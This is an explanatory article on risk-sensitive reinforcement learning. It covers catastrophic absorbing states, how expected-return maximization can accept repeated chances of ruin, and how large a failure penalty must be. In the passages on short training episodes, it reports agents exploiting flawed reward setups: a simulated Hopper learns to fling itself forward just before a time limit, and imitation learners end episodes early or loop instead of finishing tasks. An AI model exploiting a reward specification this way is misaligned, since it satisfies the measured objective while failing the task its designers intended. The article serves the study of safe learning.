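# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning objectives and irreversible failure

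## What is a catastrophic absorbing state, and what does a reinforcement learner maximize?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes its situation and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and a new situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) lists backgammon, Go, acrobatic helicopter flight and driving among the tasks agents have learned. The usual aim is to maximize the total reward on average.

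Average reward can be a poor guide when a single bad step can end all future reward. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and the safe route takes 20, so a successful trip earns 90 points by the direct route and 80 by the safe one. But the direct route runs through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route still averages about 89 points per trip, more than the safe route's 80, yet a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually and make no more deliveries.

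### States, rewards and the return

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the rewards r(s, a). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If a robot's battery level affects what happens next, the state has to include it.

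A policy, written π, is a rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Running a policy produces a string of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their sum:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. For a run of fixed length, one can set γ = 1 and add up the rewards. In an endless run that sum may be infinite, and a γ below 1 keeps the total finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step of an endless run adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter.

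The discount factor can also be read as a chance of survival. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats 1−γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so at ten steps a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to an average life of about two seconds. The arithmetic is the same as for a risk of death, but the agent's actions don't change this probability, whereas a robot can avoid the danger of the crowd by not entering it.

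The value function gives the expected return from a state s under a policy π:

V^π(s) = E[R | start in s, follow π]

The Bellman equation breaks this value into the reward now and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ]

For the best possible policy, a maximum takes the place of the average over actions:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

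An agent that takes a maximizing action in every state maximizes expected return, which is the objective of a reinforcement learner unless otherwise specified. When a step may be fatal, the agent risks losing its continuation value, the return it can still expect if it survives that step. The future term in the equation contains this value.

### Absorbing states, harmless and catastrophic

An absorbing state is one the agent can never leave, because every action leads back to it with probability 1. By convention, its reward is also zero. The Bellman equation then reduces to V = γV, so the state's value is zero whenever γ < 1.

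*On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) describes absorbing states as a theoretical construct for treating tasks that end and tasks that go on forever in a single formalism. The end of a chess game, for example, is a harmless absorbing state. In practice, the programmer then resets the agent to an initial state and a new attempt, or episode, begins.

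Absorption is not bad in itself. In a small example of Murphy's, an agent moves along a line with an absorbing state at each end, one of which is the goal. In shortest-path problems, the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination, so its losses stop only in the absorbing state. Earning zero forever is a disaster only if the agent would otherwise have earned more.

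An absorbing state is catastrophic if the agent could otherwise have earned more reward and nobody will reset it. A destroyed robot is in such a state, and so is a bankrupt trader no one will lend to. Ruin means entering a catastrophic absorbing state. Some models give a fixed reward of −c at every step after ruin instead of zero, which makes the state's value −c/(1−γ) but changes little else.

A patient's death is harder to classify. Software that chooses treatments goes on to the next patient, so for the software the death ends one episode among many, though the patient had only one. The mathematics doesn't determine where a run begins and ends, so the modeller has to choose, and that choice determines whether the model treats a death as ruin or as a poor score.

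Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, separate "error states" from harmless terminal states in the model itself and define the risk of a policy as the probability that a run ever enters an error state. Their motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake. This view is hard to reconcile with the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of one reward signal. If the hypothesis is right, an explosion is just a very large negative reward. Whether or not it is right, it is useful to record both the return and the probability of ruin for every policy.

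Ruin also differs from a large but recoverable loss. In cliff walking, a standard classroom exercise, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent can then continue, and the loss becomes small when averaged over enough good crossings. The penalty for a fall is also fixed in advance, whereas the loss from ruin is the continuation value, which depends on how much reward the agent could still have earned. An irreversible change is not always ruin, since a robot that permanently loses one of its two grippers can still work.

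*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. The paper points out that theoretical work on reinforcement learning typically rules out such harm, either by assuming that no action has irreversible effects or by resetting the agent at the start of each episode.

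### Hazard and survival

The hazard, p, is the probability of ruin on a single step. An agent that faces the same hazard at every step survives T steps with probability (1−p)^T. With p = 0.01, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 0.004%. Ruin comes after 100 steps on average, and half of all runs end by step 69. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, an agent needs a hazard of about one in 100,000.

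If the hazard varies from step to step, the chance of survival is the product (1−p₁)(1−p₂)(1−p₃)…, where each factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step given that none has happened before. Because of this conditioning, the product is exact even when the dangers at different steps are not independent. Plaut and colleagues make maximizing this product their agent's objective.

Repeated risk makes eventual ruin certain only if the sum of the hazards grows without limit. A constant hazard makes ruin certain, however small it is, but a hazard that shrinks fast enough does not. For example, if the hazard starts at 0.01 and halves with every step, the hazards sum to 0.02, and the agent has about a 98% chance of surviving forever.

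The agent also does not observe p. Plaut and colleagues note that in the real world, one observes only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. An agent that takes a 1% risk of catastrophe 50 times has about a 60% chance of avoiding it, so a clean record of that length gives the agent little information about p.

### The two-action task

A very small MDP is enough to compare objectives on. It has two states, working and ruined, and two actions.

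| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Safe | 1 | Stays working |
| Working | Risky | 3 | Stays working with probability 0.99, ruined with probability 0.01 |
| Ruined | Either | 0 | Stays ruined |

The agent collects the 3 even on the step that ruins it. The figure of 89 points for the delivery robot uses a different convention, in which the robot earns nothing on its fatal trip (0.99 × 90). The choice changes the averages by only 1% here, but exact comparisons require a consistent convention.

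One version of the task lasts 100 steps without discounting, and the other is endless with γ = 0.99. The endless version also has an effective horizon of 100 steps, and an agent that always plays safe has a return of 100 in both.

In the 100-step version always-safe earns 100 for certain. Always-risky is a gamble on how long the agent lasts. Ruin arrives on step k with probability 0.99^(k−1) × 0.01, and the return is then 3k. If ruin never comes, the return is 300. The average is

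3 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^99) = 300 × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 190

and the chance of ruin by the end is about 63%. The full distribution looks like this:

| Fate of the always-risky agent | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin in steps 1–10 | 9.6% | 3 to 30 |
| Ruin in steps 11–33 | 18.7% | 33 to 99 |
| Ruin in steps 34–66 | 20.3% | 102 to 198 |
| Ruin in steps 67–100 | 14.9% | 201 to 300 |
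| Survival | 36.6% | 300 |

Always-risky's returns vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 107 and a median of 207. Ruin is only loosely associated with a low return. Although 63% of runs end in ruin, only 28% earn less than the safe agent's 100. More than half of the ruined agents earned more than the safe one before ruin, and the average return of a ruined run is about 127. An agent ruined on step 100 has the same return, 300, as one that survives, so any objective computed from the return alone gives the two the same score.

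The timing of risk also matters. Suppose one agent plays safe for 50 steps and then risky for 50, and another does the reverse. Both have a 39.5% chance of ruin, but the first averages a total reward of about 168 and the second about 149, because the second can be ruined before it collects the reward from its safe steps.

### The objective, the algorithm and the behaviour during learning

An objective, such as expected return or the probability of survival, is a standard for ranking policies. An algorithm is a procedure for finding a policy that ranks high, and very different algorithms can serve the same objective. If the transition probabilities are known, value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge, and no agent has to act. If they are unknown, Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, while policy-gradient methods adjust the policy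 directly. Buffet and colleagues explain that the standard criterion for comparing policies is the same whether one plans with a known model or learns without one. Switching algorithms may therefore change how close an agent gets to the best policy, but it does not change which policy is best.

Exploration can ruin an agent that is still learning, even if the policy it has learned so far is safe. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and a common method is ε-greedy exploration, which takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1−ε and a random one with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the worse-looking action 5% of the time. In the two-action task, an agent that already rates the safe action higher therefore has a hazard of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per step, which gives it about a 39% chance of ruin over 1,000 steps.

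Cliff walking shows the same gap. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the cliff's edge, and an ε-greedy agent that follows those values keeps falling off. Sarsa, a related algorithm, estimates the value of what the agent actually does, including its random moves, and learns a longer path away from the edge. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both algorithms arrive at the same shortest path.

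When an agent can be reset, it loses only time and points in falls of this kind. Geibel and Wysotzki restart their agent whenever it reaches an absorbing state during learning, which is reasonable when the tank that fails is simulated. Without resets, mistakes made during learning count in full, so Plaut and colleagues score an agent on the steps it takes while learning rather than on the policy it would end up with.

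## When does maximizing expected return accept repeated chances of ruin?

An agent that maximizes expected return may accept a 1% chance of ruin every time or refuse it every time, depending on how much extra reward the risk brings and how much future reward the agent would lose.

### The acceptance threshold

In the two-action task, call the risky reward b and the continuation value V. The safe action pays 1 and leads to V for certain, so its value is 1 + γV. The risky action pays b but leads to V only with probability 1−p, so its value is b + γ(1−p)V. The risky action is better when

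b − 1 > γpV

In words, the extra reward has to exceed the hazard times the discounted continuation value.

In the endless version, an agent that always plays safe has V = 1/(1−γ), so it gains by taking the risk when

b > 1 + γp/(1−γ)

If the risk is worth taking once, it is worth taking every time, because the agent is back in the same working state after every step it survives. The best policy is therefore either always safe or always risky. With p = 0.01 and b = 3, the choice depends on γ:

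| γ | Effective horizon | Threshold for b | Value of always-safe | Value of always-risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.09 | 10 | 27.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.99 | 100 | 150.8 |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 2.99 | 200 | 200.7 |
| 0.996 | 250 steps | 3.49 | 250 | 214.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 10.99 | 1,000 | 273.0 |

At γ = 0.99 a reward of 3 is well above the threshold, so the agent takes the risk at every step and is certain to be ruined eventually. Always taking the risk has the higher expected return, so an agent that learns and calculates correctly will still choose it. At γ = 0.996 the same agent always plays safe. The switch happens at an effective horizon of about 201 steps.

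A smaller hazard doesn't remove the problem. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of one in a million, the threshold is about 1.0001, so the agent takes the risk for an extra hundredth of a percent of reward. Ruin then takes a million steps on average, but it is still certain. For any fixed γ below 1 and any extra reward, however small, the agent will accept some nonzero hazard at every step.

Discounting also favours a quick success over a likely one. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching its goal, and has a 95% chance of getting there in 10 steps by one route or a 99% chance of getting there in 20 steps by another. At γ = 0.99, the fast route has an expected return of 0.86 and the slow one 0.81. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this effect in tasks that stop as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. The effect disappears if γ = 1, or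 if every episode runs for the same fixed number of steps.

If the agent goes on losing reward after ruin, the loss at stake is the gap between V and the value of the ruined state. Even a large gap may not deter it. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, give an example in which the ruined state has a reward of −10 per step forever. The safe action has a reward of 0, the risky action has a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of ruin, and γ is 0.9. The ruined state is worth −100 and the gap is about 101. The agent takes the risk because the expected discounted loss, 0.9 × 0.01 × 101 ≈ 0.91, is slightly less than the extra reward of 1.

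Reward functions written for practical use also have implicit thresholds. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) examines nine published reward functions, comparing the undiscounted returns when a car stays parked, arrives, or crashes halfway. Under seven of the nine, crashing halfway gives a higher return than staying parked, so driving has the higher expected return however often the car crashes. For the other two, the paper calculates the collision rate at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns. Under the stricter of the two, driving still has the higher expected return for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

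### Runs with and without an end

Without discounting, which policy has the higher expected return depends on the length of the run. If the run never ends, always-safe collects an unlimited total, whereas always-risky collects 300 on average, so always-safe is better. However, an agent that takes the risk once and then plays safe forever also has an infinite expected total. Ranking it below an agent that never takes the risk requires a finer measure, such as the average reward per step.

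With a fixed end, the continuation value shrinks as the end approaches. In the two-action task with γ = 1, the agent should take the risk whenever V is below 200, because the extra reward is 2 and the hazard is 0.01. On the last step V is zero and the risk costs nothing. An agent that gambles on all of its last n steps can expect to earn

300 × (1 − 0.99^n)

which first exceeds 200 at n = 110. In a run of 1,000 steps, the best policy is therefore to play safe for 890 steps and gamble on the last 110. It earns about 1,091 on average, against 1,000 for always-safe and 300 for always-risky, and it ends in ruin about 67% of the time. In the 100-step version of the task the agent is already inside the gambling period when it starts, so always-risky is the best policy.

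The 67% chance of ruin hardly depends on the hazard. Setting the value of gambling to the end, b(1 − (1−p)^n)/p, equal to the threshold (b−1)/p gives (1−p)^n = 1/b. The agent therefore starts gambling when its chance of surviving to the end is about 1/b, which is one in three here. If the hazard were one in 10,000, the gambling period would last about 11,000 steps, and a run at least that long would still end in ruin about 67% of the time.

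Accepting a chance of ruin near the end of a run may be sensible if nothing of value follows the last step. For example, an operator can reasonably run a machine hard in the week before it is scrapped. But if the end of the run is only the end of an accounting period, the return leaves out a real loss.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples in which a time limit makes the best policy accept irreversible failure or a chance of it. In the first, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. In the second, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the exit in time. Waiting moves it forward with probability 0.5, while overtaking does so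 with probability 0.8 but has a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. With one place to go and one step left, the car should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if that fails. This gives it a 90% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 88% if it overtakes at once (assuming that the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts).

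The delivery robot of Baumann and colleagues also looks different over a whole working life. The averages of 89 points for the direct route and 80 for the safe one apply to a robot that is still intact when the trip begins, so they leave out the continuation value. Over N trips, the direct route has an expected total of

89.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(N−1)) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^N)

and the safe route earns 80N. The direct route is ahead for 22 trips. At trip 23 the safe route overtakes it, by 1,840 points to 1,839, and after 100 trips the totals are 8,000 and about 5,650.

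Counting by trips understates the advantage of the direct route, which takes half as long. If both robots work for the same number of time steps, the one on the direct route makes twice as many trips, and its lead lasts until about step 1,900. By then there is an 85% chance that someone has destroyed that robot.

A robot that maximizes its expected total over many trips therefore takes the safe route until 11 trips remain, unlike the robot in the example. It then switches to the direct route, which gives it an overall 10.5% chance of destruction. The direct route is best throughout only if the robot treats each trip as a separate problem or discounts steeply, with a factor below about 0.92 per trip. Baumann and colleagues leave open how discounting relates to their argument, but in this example much of the problem comes from the short horizon rather than from averaging.

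### Stakes that multiply

A long horizon makes an agent cautious because it raises V without raising the extra reward. A long horizon no longer has this effect when the agent can stake its winnings again.

Suppose that in each round an agent can bet any fraction f of its wealth, with a 60% chance of winning as much as it bet and a 40% chance of losing the bet. Its return is its final wealth. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f, so betting everything maximizes expected return, no matter how many rounds remain. An agent that starts with 1 and does this has an expected wealth of 1.2^T after T rounds, but its chance of having any money left is only 0.6^T. After ten rounds its expected wealth is 6.2, with a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 and a 99.4% chance of holding nothing.

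Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable telegraph line. Betting everything maximizes the gambler's expected capital, but a gambler who keeps doing so goes broke with probability one. Kelly conceded that for a fixed number of bets the right choice depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

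The horizon doesn't affect the decision to bet because a win also increases the continuation value. With n rounds left, each unit of wealth is worth 1.2^n. Losing the bet forfeits that amount and winning doubles it, so a longer game scales up the possible loss and gain by the same factor. By contrast, in the two-action task, an agent that survives a risky step has the same V as one that played safe, so a longer horizon increases only the loss. The average can mislead even when no one loses everything. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) studies a coin toss in which wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40%. Average wealth grows, while almost every player's wealth shrinks towards zero.

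An agent that maximizes expected return becomes cautious again if something limits the growth of its wealth. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week and not reinvest his winnings. Such a gambler should maximize the expected value of each bet, and will eventually get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. A ceiling on wealth has a similar effect. If the agent in the 60% game can't keep more than twice its starting wealth, betting everything once gives it an expected wealth of 1.2 times what it started with. If it instead bets a tenth of its starting wealth each time and has plenty of rounds, it reaches the ceiling about 98% of the time, for an expected wealth of about 1.97 times what it started with.

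So maximizing expected return can lead to ruin at any horizon if stakes are reinvested. If rewards are bounded, it can do so only when the horizon is short, either because γ is low or because the run is about to end.

### When the danger depends on the state

In the two-action task the hazard never changes, so the agent can only accept it or refuse it. In many real problems an agent can also move away from danger, as a trader does by building up reserves. Chen (2026) studied a model of this kind in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*. The state S is a whole number, which can be thought of as capital, and catastrophe occurs when S reaches 0. The safe action changes S by a fixed amount. The risky action raises S by w with probability q and lowers it by l otherwise. The reward is the change in S, and the agent maximizes ordinary expected discounted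 return. Chen computed the best policy for 495 combinations of parameters.

When both actions tend to increase capital, the agent plays safe near catastrophe, even though the gamble gains more on average. In the main example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, an average gain of 5.1. With γ = 0.95, the agent plays safe in the 30 states closest to catastrophe, where a single loss would ruin it, and gambles from S = 31 upwards. It is never ruined, because a loss from those higher states leaves it with at least 1.

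Chen concludes that caution near failure can emerge from continuation values alone, without being programmed in. The example doesn't fully support this, because it includes a one-off penalty of 100 for reaching catastrophe. Without the penalty, an agent at S = 1 does better to gamble at once, which is worth about 36, than to play safe until S = 31, which is worth about 29, because γ = 0.95 heavily discounts rewards thirty steps away. The continuation value still explains why the agent is careful at S = 30, where the good gamble is only one step away.

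When both actions tend to reduce capital, the pattern reverses. In Chen's example, the safe action always loses 16, while the risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. The agent plays safe while it has plenty of capital but gambles in the 16 states nearest catastrophe. In those states, the safe action causes ruin immediately, while the gamble has a 40% chance of postponing it. Ruin is inevitable in the long run under either action, and with discounting, a later catastrophe is penalized less than an earlier one. In all 69 declining settings Chen tested, the agent gambled in the states nearest catastrophe.

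Chen's main interest is the resemblance to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risks. In it, losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains, and people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Chen measures a similar imbalance in the agent's value function with the ratio

λ(S) = [V(S) − V(S−l)] / [V(S+w) − V(S)]

which is the value lost in a losing gamble divided by the value gained in a winning one. In growing settings this ratio settles to a constant far from catastrophe, and one can calculate it. Far away the agent always gambles, and V approaches the value it would have if catastrophe didn't exist. Let u(S) be the remaining shortfall. The Bellman equation gives

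u(S) = γ[q u(S+w) + (1−q) u(S−l)]

A shortfall that shrinks by a constant factor ρ with each unit of capital satisfies this equation. Writing z for ρ^w and r for l/w, the condition on z and the resulting ratio are

γ[qz + (1−q)z^(−r)] = 1, with z between 0 and 1

λ = (z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z)

In the main example, z is about 0.60 and λ is about 2.23. If the loss were the same size as the gain (r = 1), λ would still be 2.14, so most of the imbalance comes from the existence of the catastrophic state rather than from the larger loss. The formula closely matched the computed values in all 343 growing settings, with a median error of 0.14%.

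The agent gambles at every step once it is far enough from catastrophe, however high λ is. Chen also finds that a lower discount factor raises λ, although in the two-action task a lower discount factor makes the agent more willing to risk ruin.

Chen then checked whether an agent could learn this behaviour without knowing the transition probabilities. A Q-learning agent trained for 500,000 episodes, with half its actions chosen at random, reproduced both patterns. Its learned values correlated with the exact values at 0.98 in the growing example and 1.00 in the declining one. Each episode ended when the agent reached catastrophe, and the next started from a random state, so the agent could learn caution from repeated catastrophes.

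### Short training episodes and terminal states worth zero

An agent can also learn to accept ruin because its training sets the continuation value too low. One common cause is the time limit on training episodes, which keeps them short so that the agent can practise from many starting points. Pardo and colleagues point out that many implementations treat this limit as a real ending, after which the agent can earn no more reward.

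In the two-action task with γ = 0.996, always-safe is worth 250 and always-risky 215 if the task is endless. Over a 100-step episode with nothing after it, always-risky is worth about 162 and always-safe about 83. An agent trained on such episodes learns to take the risk at every step, and will keep doing so if it is then deployed in the endless task.

Pardo and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When they gave the agent a limit of 300 steps and told it how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. For tasks with no natural end, they propose treating real failures and time limits differently. After a failure, the learning algorithm counts only the last reward. At a time limit, it adds the discounted estimated value of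 the state the agent has reached. With this change, an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

The other cause is the convention that a terminal state is worth zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that programmers often treat zero as if it carried no information, but it overvalues the terminal state if rewards are always negative and undervalues it if they are always positive.

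Subtracting even a small amount from the reward at each step can change the agent's choice. Suppose the designer of the two-action task at γ = 0.996 subtracts 0.2 points a step for energy while the agent is working. The safe action now yields 0.8 points and the risky one 2.8. The risky action still yields 2 points more, but the value of always playing safe falls from 250 to 200, slightly below the 200.6 for always taking the risk. If the designer subtracts 4 points a step instead, both actions lose points, V is negative, and the agent gains by being ruined as soon as possible. The subtraction affects the agent's choice because it stops at ruin, and it would change nothing if it continued afterward.

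This has caused trouble in imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert and the algorithm has to construct the rewards itself. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined methods that train a classifier to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's and reward the agent when the classifier mistakes its actions for the expert's. These methods implicitly gave terminal states a reward of zero. Agents ended their episodes early in tasks that call for staying alive if the reward formula was always negative, and moved in loops instead of finishing the task if it was always positive. Even a formula that allows both signs caused early endings at the start of training, when the agent's actions were easy to distinguish from the expert's and most rewards were therefore negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had the algorithm learn a reward for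 the terminal state as well.

The bias is easy to miss when it suits the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, therefore includes two versions of a three-state task in which the agent can keep moving until time runs out or end the episode early. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always favours ending early does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is +1.

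Conventions for the reward on the final step, when a robot fails, still vary. Among the simulated robots in *SafeExplorer* (2026), HalfCheetah receives a penalty of 1, Go1 receives nothing, and Ant still receives its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, less some small deductions. With final rewards this small, falling lowers the return mainly through the loss of later rewards. The shared solver settings use a discount factor of 0.99, so most of that loss comes from the next few hundred steps.

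## Can a large enough penalty for failure fix the expected-return objective?

If a reward function penalizes failure too lightly, the simplest remedy is to subtract a larger penalty C from the reward on the step that causes ruin and leave the expected-return objective unchanged. The case for this is strong. A designer who would refuse a 1% chance of ruin for 2 extra points already counts ruin as a loss of more than 200 points, and the reward ought to include that loss. The agent will then turn down bad risks and still take good ones, and every standard algorithm works unchanged. The method also has a decent record. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) cites a benchmark on simulated robots in which penalty methods satisfied the safety constraints and outperformed constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm built for such constraints.

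### How large the penalty has to be

In the endless two-action task, the safe action is still worth 1 + γV, while the risky one is now worth b − pC + γ(1−p)V. With V = 1/(1−γ), the safe action is better when

C > (b−1)/p − γ/(1−γ)

The first term is the total loss from ruin above which the gamble is a bad one. The second is the part of that loss that ruin already causes by ending all future reward. With b = 3 and γ = 0.99, the penalty has to exceed 200 − 99 = 101 if the hazard is 0.01, and 2,000 − 99 = 1,901 if the hazard is 0.001. The penalty has to be larger when ruin is rarer, and the designer may not know how rare it is.

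A huge penalty doesn't entirely solve this. The agent accepts any hazard below 2/(C + 99), so with a penalty of C = 10,000 it will still take a 1-in-6,000 chance of ruin at every step, and it will eventually be ruined. That may be the right decision if ruin is as bad as losing 10,000 points, but not if the designer chose 10,000 only because it looked large.

The penalty needed also depends on the horizon. In the 100-step version, the agent has no future return to lose on the last step, so only a penalty above 200 stops it from gambling there. With a penalty of 101, it gambles on the last 69 steps and has a 50% chance of ruin.

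### Failures that follow with certainty

The calculation doesn't need the hazard if a dangerous action always leads to failure and a safe one never does. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate the penalty for this case. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't yet a failure but leads to one whatever the agent does, such as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. They assume that failure follows within H steps of entering such a state. Failure states are absorbing and give a reward of −C at every step.

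Their proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that need follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent collects at most the maximum reward r_max for H steps and then −C forever. After a safe one, it can stay safe forever and collect at least the minimum reward r_min at every step. The safe action is therefore better if

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1−γ) < r_min/(1−γ)

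which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a delay of H = 10 steps before failure, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough. With H = 100, the penalty has to be about 1.7, and if γ is also lowered to 0.9, it has to be about 37,600. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay because the agent discounts the failure by a factor of γ for each step before it happens.

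Massiani and colleagues derive a similar threshold for a one-off penalty. They also prove that, with deterministic dynamics and a limit on how long failure can take, a larger penalty does no harm, because the best policy never fails and so never incurs it. In their example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. The required penalty is 111 if the reward is 1 for being near the right orbit at any speed, and 136 if the reward function discourages high speeds. They advise penalizing the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable, which shortens the delay before the penalty. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same kind of argument to agents that learn from recorded data.

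The two-action task shows why the proof of Thomas and colleagues needs deterministic dynamics. With rewards of 1 and 3 and H = 1, their bound is −0.98, so no penalty is necessary. This is correct if the risky action always causes ruin. But if it causes ruin with probability 0.01, the required penalty is 1.02 per step after ruin, and with probability 0.001 it is 19.2. The required penalty grows as ruin becomes less likely because the agent weights the penalty by the probability of ruin, whereas the proof counts it in full.

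An appendix to the paper sketches an extension to chance outcomes. It defines an action as dangerous if, even under the best later play, the action leads to failure with probability at least p, and does so within H steps with probability at least q. The bound on C has qγ^H − p in its denominator. Under the appendix's requirement that q cannot exceed p, this denominator is negative, and with positive rewards no penalty satisfies the original inequality. A larger penalty also lowers the value of "safe" actions, because they may fail with a probability of almost p. The argument works only if dangerous actions are clearly riskier than safe ones.

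Thomas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), without the usual bonus for staying upright. Their algorithm learns a model of the dynamics, simulates 10 steps ahead and recalculates C from the rewards seen so far, with γ = 0.99. Over five runs per task, it matched or beat the returns of four model-free safety methods, with far fewer failures. With C = 0, it learned at a competitive speed but failed more often. Fixing C at higher values substantially reduced failures but slowed learning. Failures still occurred during training because the guarantee requires the model's predictions to always include the true next state, which a learned model's may not.

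### Failures that depend on chance

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows for chance by defining a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state. It looks for the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe whatever the other rewards are. Its tasks are undiscounted and always end, in either a safe or an unsafe state.

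The formula uses two properties of the task. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end, from any state and under any policy. The controllability, written K here, measures how much the choice of policy matters. For each pair of policies, one finds the starting state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. The reward for entering an unsafe state then has to be below

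(R_min − R_max) × D/K

or below R_min, if that is lower. The reasoning is that a more dangerous policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min)D in other rewards, while raising the probability of failure by at least K from some state.

In the paper's example, the agent starts two steps from its goal and one step from an unsafe state, and it loses 1 point with every step. Without a penalty it heads for the unsafe state, which ends its losses sooner. If its actions always work, D is 2 and K is 1, so the penalty is 2. If they misfire with probability 0.25, K falls to 0.5 and the penalty rises to 4, although just over 2.33 would be enough for these particular rewards. The 2023 paper presents the formula as exact, but *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) gives only upper and lower bounds. It also proves that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does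 it efficiently for every task.

The agent can instead estimate a penalty as it learns. It tracks its highest and lowest value estimates and, when it enters an unsafe state, replaces the reward with the lowest estimate minus the highest. This omits K, which is 1 in a deterministic task where the agent can reach a safe goal. In other tasks, the authors expect repeated failures to lower the value estimates and so increase the penalty.

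The endless two-action task can test both methods if one treats discounting as a 1% chance that the task ends harmlessly after each step. The penalties below include the 3 points the replacement takes away. The online figures assume that value estimates start at zero and converge smoothly.

| Hazard | Smallest sufficient penalty | Minmax formula | Online estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 401 | about 103 |
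| 1 in 1,000 | 1,901 | 2,201 | about 253 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19,901 | 20,201 | about 297 |

The formula always gives a large enough penalty here, but using it requires knowing the hazard. The online estimate gives a penalty that is barely large enough at a hazard of 1 in 100 and too small at the lower hazards. The agent's value estimates stay above zero despite occasional ruin, so the penalty never grows enough to stop the agent from taking the risk.

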